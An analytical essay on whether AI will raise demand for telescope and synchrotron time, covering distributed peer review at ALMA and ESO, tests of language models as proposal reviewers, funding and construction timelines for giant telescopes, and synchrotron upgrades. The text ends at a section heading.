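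SwissCore's *Impact of the use of LLMs in proposal writing* reports that one of the EU's calls for innovative projects drew 257 applications in 2023, 413 in 2024 and 611 in 2025. The number of proposals submitted to ALMA barely changed over the same three years. One possible reason is that telescope time is useful only to people who can analyse the data, and a limited number of people can. If AI could do the analysis as well as help write proposals, this limit would weaken.

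ALMA's recent growth has other possible causes. The Cycle 13 statistics include a new receiver, Band 2, that is absent from the Cycle 12 statistics, and new capabilities tend to attract proposals. A low acceptance rate also produces more resubmissions in later calls. *Current Metrics of EA Proposals* (Hatsukade 2026) attributes a rise in requests for ALMA's smaller dishes in Cycle 12 to a note in the call that such proposals had recently had a high success rate. Proposal counts alone cannot show whether language models explain much of the 2026 jump or very little.

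### How distributed peer review works

By 2019, ALMA's committees needed 158 reviewers in 25 panels, about three times as many people as in 2011. Each reviewer assessed around 100 proposals, and the panels then met in person to discuss the better ones. In 2021, ALMA switched most proposals to distributed peer review, in which everyone who submits a proposal must help to judge the others from the same call. Carpenter and Corvillón, who both work at ALMA, describe the steps:

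1. Each team names one of its members as a reviewer. Students may serve, which they generally could not do on the panels.
2. Software infers each reviewer's expertise from current and past proposals and assigns ten proposals to review, so that every proposal gets exactly ten reviews. Reviewers don't learn who wrote a proposal, and applicants don't learn who reviewed it.
3. Reviewers rank their ten proposals from best to worst and write comments on each. If a reviewer fails to finish, ALMA rejects the proposal of that reviewer's own team, however good it is.
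4. Reviewers can then read one another's anonymous comments and revise their rankings. They have changed only 6.5% of the ranks at this stage.
5. ALMA combines the ten ranks of each proposal into an overall list, with an adjustment that keeps the broad fields of astronomy on an equal footing.

Panels still judge the Large Programs, about 2% of the total.

ESO uses a similar system, but its reviewers give grades instead of ranks (Jerabkova, Patat and colleagues, 2025). The system matches reviewers to proposals by keywords, which can go out of date if users don't update them. ESO reserves panels for large requests. In Period 117, the panels judged 30% of the proposals, which accounted for 76% of the requested time.

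Distributed review is also fast enough for ESO's new Fast Track scheme, which shortens the wait between an idea and an observation. The first call closed on 15 June 2026, reviewers had to finish by 7 July, and observations could begin on 1 September. By comparison, more than seven months passed between the deadline and the first observations for Period 117. The Fast Track call drew 244 proposals requesting about 1,970 hours, 4.3 times the 460 available (ESO (2026)).

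The main advantage of this system is that every new proposal comes with a new reviewer. That is presumably why Webb's operator has warned Cycle 6 applicants that they may have to review in Cycle 7. But the number of reviewers grows only if new people submit. In ALMA's Cycle 12, 1,106 people wrote 15,931 reviews, about 14 each. If AI let the same people submit ten times as many proposals, each would have to write about 144 reviews, more than the old panel members did.

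### How the results compare with panels

Carpenter and Corvillón compared eight cycles of panel review with five of distributed review, using more than 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews. Mostly the same groups of applicants did well under both systems. Proposals from North America and Europe ranked above average, and those from newcomers ranked below. The rankings of proposals led by East Asian astronomers improved, but this began a year after the switch to distributed review and before language models were widely available. The most experienced applicants began to lose some of their advantage two years before the switch, when ALMA started to obscure who led each proposal.

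The new system did not narrow the range of subjects either. Under both systems, the top 15% of proposals covered about 87% of the scientific keywords that applicants used in that cycle.

Individual reviewers often disagree. More than a quarter of proposals under distributed review received the best possible rank from one reviewer and the worst from another. When two reviewers read the same pair of proposals, they agreed on which was better only 56–57% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Panel members agreed no more often before they met. After discussion they agreed 63–71% of the time, though some of this agreement may come from members persuading one another rather than from better judgement.

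Reviewers in Cycle 12 also rated a sample of one another's comments without seeing the ranks. They rated 54% as high quality, 36% as adequate and 10% as low. Only about a fifth of eligible reviewers took part, and they were more diligent than average. Even if only 10% of reviews are poor, an applicant who receives ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one poor review.

ALMA introduced full anonymity at the same time as distributed review, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes. It also measures how reviewers behave, not what the chosen observations discovered. But it gives good reason to think ALMA's rankings did not get noticeably worse when it gave up its panels.

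### What a larger choice is worth

In the bell-curve model for Webb, ten times as many equally good proposals produced a gain of about 0.9 standard deviations of merit under perfect review. Under imperfect review, that gain is multiplied by r, the correlation between a proposal's overall score and its merit.

The ALMA data allow a rough estimate of the highest plausible r. Suppose each reviewer sees a quality that all reviewers would recognise, plus some random personal error. If two reviewers' scores have a correlation of ρ, they should agree on a pair of proposals with probability

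P = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Agreement of 56.5% implies that ρ is about 0.20, so a single review is a poor guide. Averaging ten reviews cancels much of the error:

r² = 10ρ / (1 + 9ρ) ≈ 0.72, so r ≈ 0.85.

For comparison, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that when two committees at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS scored the same 166 papers in 2014, their scores correlated at 0.55. By the same reasoning, each committee's scores correlated at about 0.74 with the quality that reviewers recognise in common.

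However, reviewers can share a bias, for instance towards fashionable topics. This lowers the correlation between their scores and true merit by an unknown amount, so the table also includes r = 0.5. It also covers the case where the additional proposals are on average one standard deviation worse than the original ones. Each figure is the average merit of the accepted proposals, in standard deviations above the mean of the original proposals. The number of accepted proposals is the same in every case.

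| Quality of review | One in ten accepted | Ten times the proposals, equally good | Ten times the proposals, added ones worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (r = 1) | 1.75 | 2.67 | 1.96 |
| r = 0.85 | 1.49 | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| r = 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.33 | 0.59 |

When the added proposals are worse, most of the gain disappears even with perfect review. With weak review, the quality of the accepted programme falls from 0.88 to 0.59 because many mediocre proposals get in by luck. More applicants improve the selection only if their proposals are reasonably good or the reviewers are good at spotting weak ones.

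AI could affect both conditions. A model that checks the archive and simulates the observation beforehand might raise the quality of the added proposals. But if AI makes every proposal equally fluent and confident, reviewers lose some of the clues they now use, and r falls.

### The cost of applying

If each of ALMA's 15,931 reviews in Cycle 12 took an hour, the total would be about eight years of full-time work, or nearly four hours of reviewing for every hour offered on the main array. Writing the proposals probably takes more time. If each of the 1,640 proposals took a week of work (an invented figure), the total would be about 33 working years, including about 28 spent on proposals that ALMA turned down. Some of this effort is still useful, because writing a proposal can sharpen an idea and a team can submit a revised version later.

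Cheaper writing may not reduce the total. Suppose an award is worth V hours of work to the team that wins it, a proposal takes c hours to prepare, and the observatory makes K awards. With N similar proposals, the chance of success is K/N. Teams keep entering as long as their expected gain, KV/N, exceeds c, so entry stops when

N = KV / c, or N × c = KV.

Together, the applicants then put in as much effort as the awards are worth to them. If AI cuts c to a tenth, ten times as many proposals arrive, the total effort of preparing them stays the same, and reviewers have ten times as much to read. This is an extreme case, because real astronomers have limited ideas and patience, but AI would loosen the first limit and perhaps the second.

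Requiring applicants to review other proposals slows the growth in submissions because it adds to the time each one takes. If writing a proposal takes 40 hours and the ten required reviews take another 10, the total is 50 hours. If writing became ten times faster, the total would fall to 14 hours, so the number of proposals would grow about 3.6-fold instead of tenfold.

### Language models as reviewers

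If AI also reviewed the proposals, reading them would cost very little. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (Ding, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on past proposals for three beamlines at the Spallation Neutron Source, a user facility in Tennessee for studying materials with neutron beams. In each of 20 proposal rounds, a language model compared every pair of proposals and picked the better one. The researchers then used these wins and losses to rank the proposals, much as chess players are ranked.

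The model's rankings had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 with the human ones, depending on the round. Part of this agreement is artificial, because the researchers used each ranking to break ties in the other. They report that every correlation is at least 0.5 once they drop the 10% of proposals with the largest disagreement, but dropping those proposals is bound to raise the correlations.

They then checked which of the accepted proposals had led to publications. Neither ranking clearly separated the productive proposals from the unproductive ones. Ding and colleagues correctly conclude that the model is no worse than people at this task, but the result is at least as worrying for human review. It may be less worrying than it looks, because the test leaves out the proposals that reviewers rejected, and a count of papers is a crude measure of merit.

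The model is much cheaper than human reviewers. A human review costs an estimated $55, and a comparison by the model about half a cent. Ranking all 1,839 of ALMA's Cycle 13 proposals this way would take 1.7 million comparisons and cost about $7,800 if the proposals were as short as the two-page ones in the test.

A test on astronomy proposals gave less encouraging results. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *AstroReview*, gave a system of AI reviewers 13,411 abstracts of successful Hubble proposals and a damaged version of each, made by deleting and shuffling sentences and replacing precise details with vague ones. Their full system accepted 87% of the genuine abstracts but rejected only 47% of the damaged ones. A simpler version with one AI reviewer accepted 80% of the genuine abstracts and rejected 58% of the damaged ones, which is slightly better overall.

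Rejected Hubble proposals are confidential, so the researchers used the damaged abstracts instead. These are poor substitutes, because they still describe projects that a committee once thought worth doing. Even so, a reviewer that approves more than half of them is no help to a committee that must reject nine proposals in ten.

In a second experiment, an AI author revised drafts using the AI reviewer's comments, and the acceptance rate rose from about 33% to 99% after one revision. Wang and colleagues present this as a sign that the feedback improves proposals. It may equally show that one model can easily learn to write drafts that another model accepts. The reviewer could then no longer distinguish between the drafts.

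*Scientific Text Analysis with Robots applied to observatory proposals* (Jerabkova, Boffin and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier ESO trial with five real proposals, in which the versions that ChatGPT had adjusted tended to receive lower grades than the originals. Newer models have surpassed those used in all of these tests, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best AI could review proposals today. For now, the strongest case is for using AI as an assistant that flags duplicates, technical errors and cases where its ranking differs sharply from the human one.

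### Caps, lotteries and reviewing duties

The simplest way to manage a growing number of proposals is to limit how many each person may submit. Arbuzov and colleagues, independent researchers, simulated such limits for machine-learning conferences using a model they had fitted to the NeurIPS results. A cap of 20 papers per author, which one conference has adopted, would affect fewer than 0.2% of its authors. In the simulation, a stricter cap of two papers per lead author cut reviewing hours by 24% but kept about 6% of the best papers from being submitted. Rules that favour people with earlier successes saved little reviewing time and mostly affected newcomers.

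A cap of two or three telescope proposals per lead applicant would probably do little harm today, because few people submit many. It would matter much more if AI made proposals almost effortless to write, because it would limit the total according to the number of astronomers. Teams could partly evade the cap by having each member lead a proposal.

Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* describes a different proposal, in which funders would give more weight to a team's past and current research and less to the text of its application. ALMA and Webb would have to give up anonymous review to do this, and anonymous review reduced the advantage of established applicants at ALMA.

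In a lottery, the observatory would screen out weak proposals and draw the winners at random from the rest, as the Swiss National Science Foundation has tried with grants. In the bell-curve model, if an observatory accepts one proposal in ten, drawing from the best fifth instead of taking the top tenth lowers the average merit of accepted proposals from 1.75 to 1.40 with perfect review, and from 0.88 to 0.70 with r = 0.5. Applicants would have less reason to spend days polishing a proposal that is already good enough. But a lottery rewards anyone who submits many adequate proposals, which AI is well suited to producing, so it would need a cap on submissions.

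Reviewing duties look like the best of these measures, because they make people who submit more also read more, and ALMA's experience suggests that the resulting rankings are reliable. Their weakness is that busy applicants can hand the reading to a language model. If all ten reviewers of a proposal used the same model, they would make the same mistakes, and averaging would no longer cancel them. If the model were as erratic as a single human reviewer, the correlation between the averaged reviews and the quality that reviewers recognise in common would fall from 0.85 to 0.45.

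## How long new telescopes take to fund and build

The direct remedy for a shortage of telescope time is another telescope, and the pessimists' fourth premise is that AI would not make one available sooner. The table compares Webb with five other recent projects to show how long the wait is now. ESO's Extremely Large Telescope (ELT) and the Giant Magellan Telescope, both in Chile, and the Thirty Meter Telescope (TMT), planned for Hawaii, have main mirrors 25 to 39 metres across, against about 10 metres for the largest working today. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile and the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope are survey telescopes, which photograph large areas of sky for many users at once.

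| Telescope | Formal proposal | Main funding approved | Building began | First light or launch | Early cost estimate | Later cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | 1996 | 2008 | 2004 | 2021 | $1–3.5 billion | $10 billion |
| ELT | 2006 | 2014 | 2014 | 2029 expected | €1.1 billion (2012) | €1.3 billion (2020) |
| Giant Magellan | 2004 | incomplete | 2015 | 2032 at the earliest | $0.7 billion (2012) | $2.6 billion (2024) |
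| TMT | 2003 | incomplete | not begun on site | mid-2030s at the earliest | $1 billion (2009) | $3.9 billion (2024) |
| Rubin | 2001 | 2014 | 2015 | 2025 | $0.47 billion (2010) | $0.66 billion (2019) |
| Roman | 2010 | 2020 | 2020 | 2026 | $1.6 billion (2010) | about $4 billion |

The lead time from these proposals was roughly 16 years for Roman, 24 for Rubin and 25 for Webb. The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. Astronomers held a first workshop on a successor to Hubble in 1989, and counting from then would make Webb's lead time 32 years.

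The 2024 costs come from the *US ELT External Evaluation Panel Report* (2024), which outside experts wrote for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of ground-based astronomy in the United States. Rubin's cost comes from De Becker, and Roman's comes from *NASA*, a Greek news report by Dnews. The estimates use prices from different years and don't all cover the same work, but inflation explains only part of the growth. The Giant Magellan's $0.7 billion would be about $0.95 billion in 2024 prices, well below $2.6 billion.

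Roman launched from Florida on 30 August 2026, and NASA describes it as ahead of schedule and on budget. It met the budget NASA set once the design was firm, but not the $1.6 billion astronomers expected in 2010. The telescope was also nearly cancelled in 2025, according to Popular Science's *NASA’s Nancy Grace Roman space telescope launches*. NSF has announced that Rubin has begun its main survey, about five years after the opening date in De Becker's table. The ELT, still under construction, passed another milestone in July 2026 (Gohd (2026), *Extremely Large Telescope reaches a major milestone*), but its first light has slipped from 2028, the date in the NSF panel's report, to 2029.

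### How the United States pays for a ground telescope

Every ten years, American astronomers rank the projects they want in the decadal survey. The latest, published in 2021, ranked a share in the two American-led giant telescopes, the Giant Magellan and the TMT, first among ground-based projects. A high rank brings no money by itself. NSF takes a project through conceptual, preliminary and final design, and outside reviewers examine it at the end of each phase. The National Science Board, which governs NSF, must then approve construction. NSF then requests the money from Congress through an account reserved for large facilities, and Congress votes on the funding every year during construction.

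The account held about $234 million in 2024. Each of the two giant telescopes needs $1.6 billion from NSF, which is nearly seven years of the whole account at that level. Other projects also depend on NSF's money. *Schedule Delays Continue for Some Major and Midscale Research Infrastructure Projects* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, counts 21 NSF infrastructure projects, 13 of which cost at least $100 million each.

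The National Science Board asked the National Science Foundation (NSF) for a way to choose between the Giant Magellan Telescope and the Thirty Meter Telescope, according to TMT International Observatory's *NSB Announces Support Plans for US-ELTP*. NSF chose the Giant Magellan in its May 2025 budget request, which also proposed cutting the agency's $9 billion budget by 56% (Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Science Foundation defunds long stalled controversial Thirty Meter Telescope* (2025)).

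The Giant Magellan has few obstacles left apart from money. Its partners own the site, have the permits they need and have finished excavating the foundation, according to the NSF panel and to University of Arizona's *Giant Magellan Telescope advances to National Science Foundation final design phase*. By 2024 they had spent over $500 million of the $850 million they had committed. They are also paying for the final design phase, which NSF traditionally covers. That phase runs from June 2025 to 2027, according to GlobeNewswire's *Korea Astronomy and Space Science Institute Increases Investment in Giant Magellan Telescope* (2026). Construction would still need NSF's $1.6 billion.

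### Where Webb's years went

Of Webb's 25 years, roughly eight went to design and technology, eleven to manufacture, and six to assembly and testing. The 1996 proposal was for an infrared telescope much larger than Hubble. Such a telescope has to work at about −230 °C, or its own heat would hide the faint light it is meant to detect, and no rocket could carry a mirror that size unfolded. Engineers therefore had to invent a folding mirror and a sunshield as big as a tennis court, and NASA wanted ten new technologies proven before it committed to a cost and a date.

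Manufacture began in 2004 with the mirror's 18 beryllium segments. Beryllium changes shape slightly as it cools, so opticians polished each segment, chilled it, measured the change and polished it again to compensate. They finished in 2011. By then the project had run short of money. An independent panel concluded in 2010 that the technical work was sound and that the problems were in budgeting and management. Each year's budget had too little in reserve, so managers postponed work, which made it more expensive. In 2011 a committee of the House of Representatives voted to cancel the telescope. NASA saved it with a new plan that raised the cost to $8.8 billion and moved the launch to 2018.

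Technicians started mounting the segments on the telescope in late 2015. In 2017 the assembled telescope spent about a hundred days in a giant vacuum chamber in Houston, where engineers tested it in the cold. Several avoidable mistakes followed. Workers cleaned valves in the propulsion system with the wrong solvent, and fasteners came off the sunshield's cover during a test that simulated launch noise. In 2018 a second independent board estimated that human errors had delayed the project by about a year and a half and added about $600 million to its cost.

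### Where the Thirty Meter Telescope's years went

The partners in the Thirty Meter Telescope (TMT), who include the University of California, Caltech, Canada, India and Japan, spent about six years designing the telescope and searching for a site before choosing Mauna Kea in 2009. The mountain already had several observatories, and many Native Hawaiians regard it as sacred. In 2015 Hawaii's Supreme Court annulled the building permit because the state's land board had issued it before hearing all the objections. A court upheld a second permit in 2018, but protesters blocked the road in 2019 and construction did not start (Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Nie chcą miliarda euro za zbudowanie teleskopu na Wyspach Kanaryjskich*).

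NSF could not pay for the telescope without a federal environmental review. It began one in July 2022, with a legal limit of two years, and later extended it to the end of 2026 (West Hawaii Today's *Enviromental review extended for TMT* (2024)).

Opposition continues, and in June 2026 a Native Hawaiian group served the project with a formal demand to stop (Maui Now's *Notice to Cease and Desist pursuit of TMT construction on Maunakea* (2026)). La Provincia's *La oposición de medio millón de nativos a la construcción del TMT* (2026) reports that the group relies on an online petition with more than 500,000 signatures, and treats it as representing a third of Hawaii's 1.4 million people. Anyone in the world can sign such a petition, so it is weak evidence of opinion in Hawaii. The blockades are better evidence that opponents can stop work.

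Spain then offered up to €1 billion in public finance to build the telescope on the island of La Palma, where the permits, studies and engineering were complete (Diario de Avisos, *La Palma lamenta el descarte del TMT*, 2026). The Canary Islands' astrophysics institute reports that on 18 September 2026 the project told Spain its partners could not reach the consensus they needed to accept (IAC, 2026). Some astronomers had objected that La Palma is lower and warmer than Mauna Kea, which weakens observations in the mid-infrared. Mauna Kea remains the preferred site (Dayton, *TMT Doubles Down On Mauna Kea, Declines Spain's $1B Proposal*, 2026).

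Two decisions late in 2026 revived the project. In November the University of Hawaii's regents amended their plan for the mountain to favour reusing existing observatory sites, but kept a limit of nine working observatories by the end of 2033 (University of Hawaiʻi News' *UH regents amend Maunakea Master Plan to prioritize reuse of observatory sites* (2026)). The vote opens a new path for the TMT but could also set off new protests (Dayton's *Thirty Meter Telescope Gets New Life With Hawaiʻi Regents’ Vote* (2026)). On 2 December NSF moved the telescope into final design. The TMT is not requesting NSF money for now, it must pass quarterly checks, and even a successful final review would not guarantee construction (EconoTimes' *NSF Advances Thirty-Meter Telescope Project to Final Design Phase*).

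In December 2024, the NSF panel expected first light for the TMT in 2032 at the earliest, eight years later. If those eight years instead start in December 2026, the TMT would open in 2034, assuming no further dispute over the site. The partners hoped to raise $2 billion and NSF's share would be $1.6 billion, which leaves $0.3 billion of the $3.9 billion budget unaccounted for.

Engineers have meanwhile kept working. By 2024 the project had spent $700 million, and 84% of the telescope's subsystems were in final design, ready for production or in production. In *TMT International Observatory*, Liu lists further design reviews between November 2025 and January 2026. Of the 23 years since 2003, the project spent about nine getting a lawful permit after the site was chosen, and another eight dealing with protests, funding and the search for an alternative site.

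### Which steps AI could shorten

Design is the easiest step to speed up. At NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, the engineer Ryan McClelland gives software the loads that a bracket or frame must bear and the points where it attaches, and the software generates a shape within an hour or two. NASA says that such parts can weigh up to two thirds less than conventional ones and that a prototype can be ready in a week. One such part supports a balloon-borne telescope. In 2025 the physicist Mario Krenn and two colleagues used an algorithm to search for new layouts of gravitational-wave detectors, and published fifty that outperform the best human designs in simulation. Nobody has built one, and the result doesn't address how soon a detector could open.

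If AI had halved the eight years of design and technology work on Webb, the telescope would have flown four years earlier. AI could perhaps also have saved another 1.5 years by preventing the human errors, since language models can check a cleaning procedure against a valve maker's instructions. Together, these savings come to 5.5 years, or 22% of the lead time. A telescope proposed in 2026 with Roman's lead time would open in 2042, and the same percentage saving would bring that forward to about 2038. This estimate is generous, because much of Webb's early work was building and testing prototypes.

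Faster design would have saved the TMT almost no time, because its engineers would have reached the dispute over Mauna Kea sooner and then waited longer. AI could help draft an environmental review or sort thousands of public comments, but a review also includes consultation with people who have a stake in the mountain, and faster paperwork may not change the minds of those who oppose the telescope.

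Manufacture lies in between. The University of Arizona cast the Giant Magellan's first mirror in 2005 and finished it in 2012, and by 2024 the project had completed three of the seven it needs. A newly cast mirror of this size takes about three months to cool, and polishing alternates with measurement until the surface is accurate enough. Better control software could reduce the number of rounds. A second polishing machine would probably help more, but it would need funding.

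AI could plausibly also help forecast cost and schedule more accurately. Projects sometimes survive because their estimates are too low, as with Webb's running costs. If AI forecasts gave Congress the true price in advance, fewer telescopes might overrun, but Congress might also approve fewer of them.

AI could affect budgets more strongly in two other ways. If it makes economies much richer, governments and donors will have more to spend. A large supply of AI researchers would also raise the value of each hour that a new telescope provides. Both effects could lead funders to start more telescopes, but they would add few observing hours in the following ten years, because even Roman took six years from approval of its main funding to launch.

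### The case for faster building

The long timelines come from a few enormous, one-off machines, and some telescopes are built much faster. Caltech has completed the design of the Deep Synoptic Array, a radio telescope of 1,650 dishes in Nevada, each about 6 metres wide, and expects to finish it by 2029. The charity Schmidt Sciences is backing it, so it doesn't depend on yearly votes in Congress. It should survey the sky about 100 times faster than any existing radio telescope (Sözcü's *Vadinin ortasına dev kulak yerleştirdiler*). To save money, engineers are adapting thousands of metal cake tins as components, according to Al Jazeera's *تلسكوب المصفوفة العميقة الشاملة يستعد لتغيير علم الفلك إلى الأبد*.

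The array still builds on ten years of earlier NSF-supported work with smaller instruments. Its dishes are also far easier to make than mirrors. A reflecting surface should be accurate to about a twentieth of the wavelength it collects, which is 7.5 millimetres for radio waves 15 centimetres long and about 25 nanometres, or 300,000 times finer, for visible light.

Repetition has helped optical telescopes too. ESO built the four main units of the Very Large Telescope to one design, and all four reached first light within about 28 months, between May 1998 and September 2000. The TMT would repeat one basic component 492 times in its main mirror, and it draws heavily on the Keck telescopes. The NSF panel judged its technological risk relatively low for that reason, but it is still the furthest from completion of the six.

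Private money paid for much of American astronomy, including most of the Hale telescope in California and the two Keck telescopes. But the new giant telescopes cost roughly six to ten times as much as the two Kecks did, even before adjusting for inflation since 2019. The Giant Magellan's partners have raised more than both Kecks cost, but they still have less than half of what they need.

Cheaper rockets would do little directly to reduce the cost of a space telescope. Roman's launch contract was worth about $255 million, around 6% of the mission's cost. The indirect saving could be larger. Webb had to fold because its mirror was wider than its rocket, and a good part of its testing was to make sure it would unfold. A roomier and cheaper rocket could carry a heavier, simpler telescope. Astronomers would have to design for that rocket from the start, so only telescopes not yet being built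 would benefit.

### Survey telescopes

Rubin and Roman add capacity differently from the giants because most of their time goes to planned surveys. Astronomers can study the resulting images without having to win time for each target. Rubin's camera covers an area about 45 times that of the full Moon in one exposure and photographs the southern sky every few nights. The same exposure can serve teams studying asteroids, exploding stars and distant galaxies.

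Roman has a mirror the same size as Hubble's but sees more than 100 times as much sky at once. It can survey about a thousand times faster, partly because it needs little time between observations. Nicky Fox, NASA's head of science, said that Roman can do in a month what would take Hubble a century (collectSPACE's *NASA launches Roman Space Telescope to provide wide view of cosmos* (2026)). At a thousand times the speed, the figure would be about 83 years. Roman has this advantage over Hubble only in wide surveys, not in observing a single faint galaxy, and Webb can see deeper than either because its mirror is much larger.

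One of Roman's first large programmes will spend 386 hours on one patch of sky. Its 130 scientists, from 62 institutions, aim to match the depth of Hubble's deepest image over an area about 140 times larger (Spider's Web's *Nowy teleskop zajrzy w przeszłość. Webb może mieć groźnego konkurenta*). NASA releases Roman's data without a period of exclusive use, so the second premise fails here, as it does for Webb's public archive. A thousand AI researcher-equivalents could analyse the data from those 386 hours without delaying one another.

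A survey's planners still have to decide which parts of the sky to observe, through which filters and for how long. Those choices limit which questions the data can answer, and an astronomer who needs different observations must apply for time on another telescope.

### More discoveries than telescopes can follow up

Rubin compares each new image with older ones of the same patch of sky and issues a public alert wherever something has moved or changed in brightness. Its planners expect 7 to 10 million alerts on a typical night. Most come from asteroids and stars that constantly vary, but some come from new events, such as a star exploding as a supernova. Astronomers usually want a spectrum to learn what exploded and how far away it was, but Rubin cannot take spectra.

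ESO's new 4MOST instrument, also in Chile, can take more than 2,000 spectra at once. One of its programmes aims to observe at least 30,000 of these short-lived events over five years while they are still visible, or about 16 a night. Rubin should find about ten million supernovae in ten years, or roughly 2,700 a night. The programme could therefore cover about 0.6% of them, mostly the brighter ones. Other telescopes will observe more, but not all of the rest. If each supernova needed one hour on a large telescope (an invented but reasonable figure), observing a single night's discoveries would take about 340 telescopes eight hours each.

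Astronomers don't need a spectrum of every supernova. Software already sorts alerts by type, and better AI could pick the sixteen most informative events out of 2,700. AI can also sometimes make a supernova's spectrum unnecessary. In 2024 the Dark Energy Survey published an analysis of 1,635 supernovae of the type that astronomers use to measure the expansion of the universe. Machine learning had identified them from how they brightened and faded. The sample was nearly eight times as large as the one in the survey's earlier analysis, which used 207 supernovae with spectra of their own. The method still depended on spectra of the galaxies in which the stars exploded, but astronomers can take those at any time after the explosion, and several hundred at once.

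The substitution works less well when each object must be confirmed individually. Roman should find between 60,000 and 200,000 candidate planets around other stars, but astronomers will be able to confirm only a small fraction of them (The Planetary Society's *The Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope has launched*). Astronomers usually confirm a planet by measuring the slight wobble it causes in its star, which takes repeated spectra on a large telescope. Most of Roman's stars are too faint for that. AI can rank the candidates and discard many false ones, but observing the rest still means competing for telescope time.

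## Upgrades and automated experiments at synchrotrons

Synchrotrons are easier to expand than telescopes because the owner can replace the ring while keeping the building and many of the experimental stations around it. Two of the largest synchrotrons have done this since 2018. Researchers have also begun to let AI agents set up and steer experiments at synchrotrons. These facilities therefore provide evidence on how fast capacity can grow and what researchers can get from an hour of beam time by using AI.

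### How one ring makes X-rays for many teams

Electrons circle the ring at almost the speed of light and give off X-rays whenever magnets bend their path. The strongest beams come from undulators, which are rows of magnets with alternating poles that make the electrons wiggle. If the magnets are fairly weak, the wavelength of the X-rays is about

λ = λᵤ / (2γ²),

where λᵤ is the distance over which the row of magnets repeats, and γ is the electron's energy divided by its energy at rest. The European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF) in Grenoble and the Advanced Photon Source (APS) near Chicago both use electrons of 6 billion electronvolts, for which γ is about 11,700. Magnets that repeat every 2 centimetres then produce X-rays with a wavelength of about 0.07 nanometres. That is shorter than the distance between atoms in most solids, so the X-rays can reveal how the atoms are arranged.

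Each electron loses very little energy per lap. At Diamond, Britain's synchrotron, it loses about 1 million of its 3 billion electronvolts, according to Fielder (2025) in *Diamond Update*. Radio waves in the ring replace the lost energy, so one beamline takes almost nothing from the next. The APS supplies more than 70 beamlines, according to WTTW's *Argonne National Laboratory’s Advanced Photon Source Gets $815M Upgrade*.

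### Demand at each station

The ESRF runs its ring day and night, so it grants time in eight-hour shifts. In 2017 it accepted 1,022 proposals and allocated 14,752 shifts to them (ESRF (2017)), an average of 14 shifts each, or nearly five days.

For 2023, ESRF's *Highlights 2023* lists 27,456 requested shifts and 14,223 allocated ones. The allocated shifts come to about 114,000 hours, which would keep a single station busy for 13 years. The ratio of requested to allocated time was 1.9, far below Webb's factor of 12.5, but it varied between fields:

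| Field (selected) | Shifts requested | Shifts allocated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 846 | 273 | 3.1 |
| Applied materials science | 5,394 | 2,212 | 2.4 |
| Chemistry | 4,404 | 1,989 | 2.2 |
| Hard condensed matter | 5,744 | 2,812 | 2.0 |
| Life sciences | 1,790 | 996 | 1.8 |
| Structural biology | 3,682 | 3,064 | 1.2 |
| All fields | 27,456 | 14,223 | 1.9 |

A team that studies polluted soil usually can't use a spare shift on a station built for protein crystals. Structural biologists have the easiest time getting shifts, probably because robots change their samples and groups pool their shifts, and perhaps because software now predicts many protein structures. In small fields, the oversubscription ratio varies a good deal from year to year. The ratio for environmental science was only 2.0 in 2022, according to ESRF's *Highlights 2022*.

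Oversubscription varies more among single beamlines. In the first half of 2026, the Advanced Light Source (ALS) in Berkeley, California, granted 94% of the time teams requested on one infrared station but only 27% on MAESTRO, a station for studying surfaces and materials. These shares correspond to oversubscription factors of 1.1 and 3.7. At MAX IV, a Swedish synchrotron, the factor for the autumn 2026 call, based on proposals instead of hours, ranged from 1.07 on a station for protein crystals to 5.00 on one for very short X-ray pulses.

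MAX IV's four latest calls drew 425 and 454 proposals in 2025, then 497 and 529 in 2026, a rise of 17% from one year to the next. The number of accepted proposals fell by 6%, from 412 to 387, so the acceptance rate dropped from 47% to 38%.

### What a new ring costs

The main purpose of a new ring is higher brightness, the number of X-rays per second within a narrow band of wavelengths, divided by the area they come from and the angle over which they spread. Stronger and more closely spaced magnets squeeze the electrons into a thinner beam, so the X-rays come from a smaller source.

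| Synchrotron | Project launched or approved | Cost | Time without beam | Change in the beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESRF | 2015 | €150 million | 20 months, to August 2020 | about 100 times brighter |
| APS | 2018 | $815 million | 14 months, to June 2024 | up to 500 times brighter |
| Diamond | 2023 | £500 million | 18 months from December 2027 (planned) | electron beam about 17 times tighter |

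The two shutdown figures have different endpoints. The ESRF's 20 months (Martinez-Criado, 2026) ended when users returned, which *X-ray science using the ESRF—extremely brilliant source* dates to 25 August 2020. The APS's 14 months ended when the first X-rays reached a single beamline, according to the Advanced Photon Source's *Progress In Pictures*. Ten months later, in April 2025, the APS was still bringing its other beamlines back into operation, at first with a weaker and less reliable beam.

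The APS project, which also added nine beamlines, took more than a decade to plan and complete, according to *Argonne celebrates successful completion of the APS Upgrade* (2026). Unlike most of the telescopes in the previous section, it finished on budget and ahead of schedule (HPCAT). Its builders knew the site, owned the building and had a working machine to copy.

A shutdown stops every station at once. At the 2017 rate, the ESRF's users lost about 24,600 shifts during its 20-month shutdown. That loss is modest if the new ring lasts. Twenty months is 8% of twenty years, so the ring makes up the loss over that period if each remaining month yields 9% more science than before.

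Diamond's users will be the next to wait through a shutdown. The last planned call before it had a deadline of 30 September 2026, according to Diamond Light Source's *Diamond II*, and Pollution Solutions' *Diamond Light Source II* expects the ring to be off until June 2029. Many of Diamond's roughly 14,000 users will look for time elsewhere, but the Advanced Light Source (ALS) plans to be closed over the same months. The new ALS ring should make its beams at least a hundred times brighter (Berkeley Lab). The ALS had planned a one-year shutdown starting in October 2025, then moved the start to June 2026, partly because of supply problems. The shutdown will now start no earlier than October 2027 and last about 22 months (Advanced Light Source).

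### Why a hundredfold gain in brightness gives fewer than a hundred times the experiments

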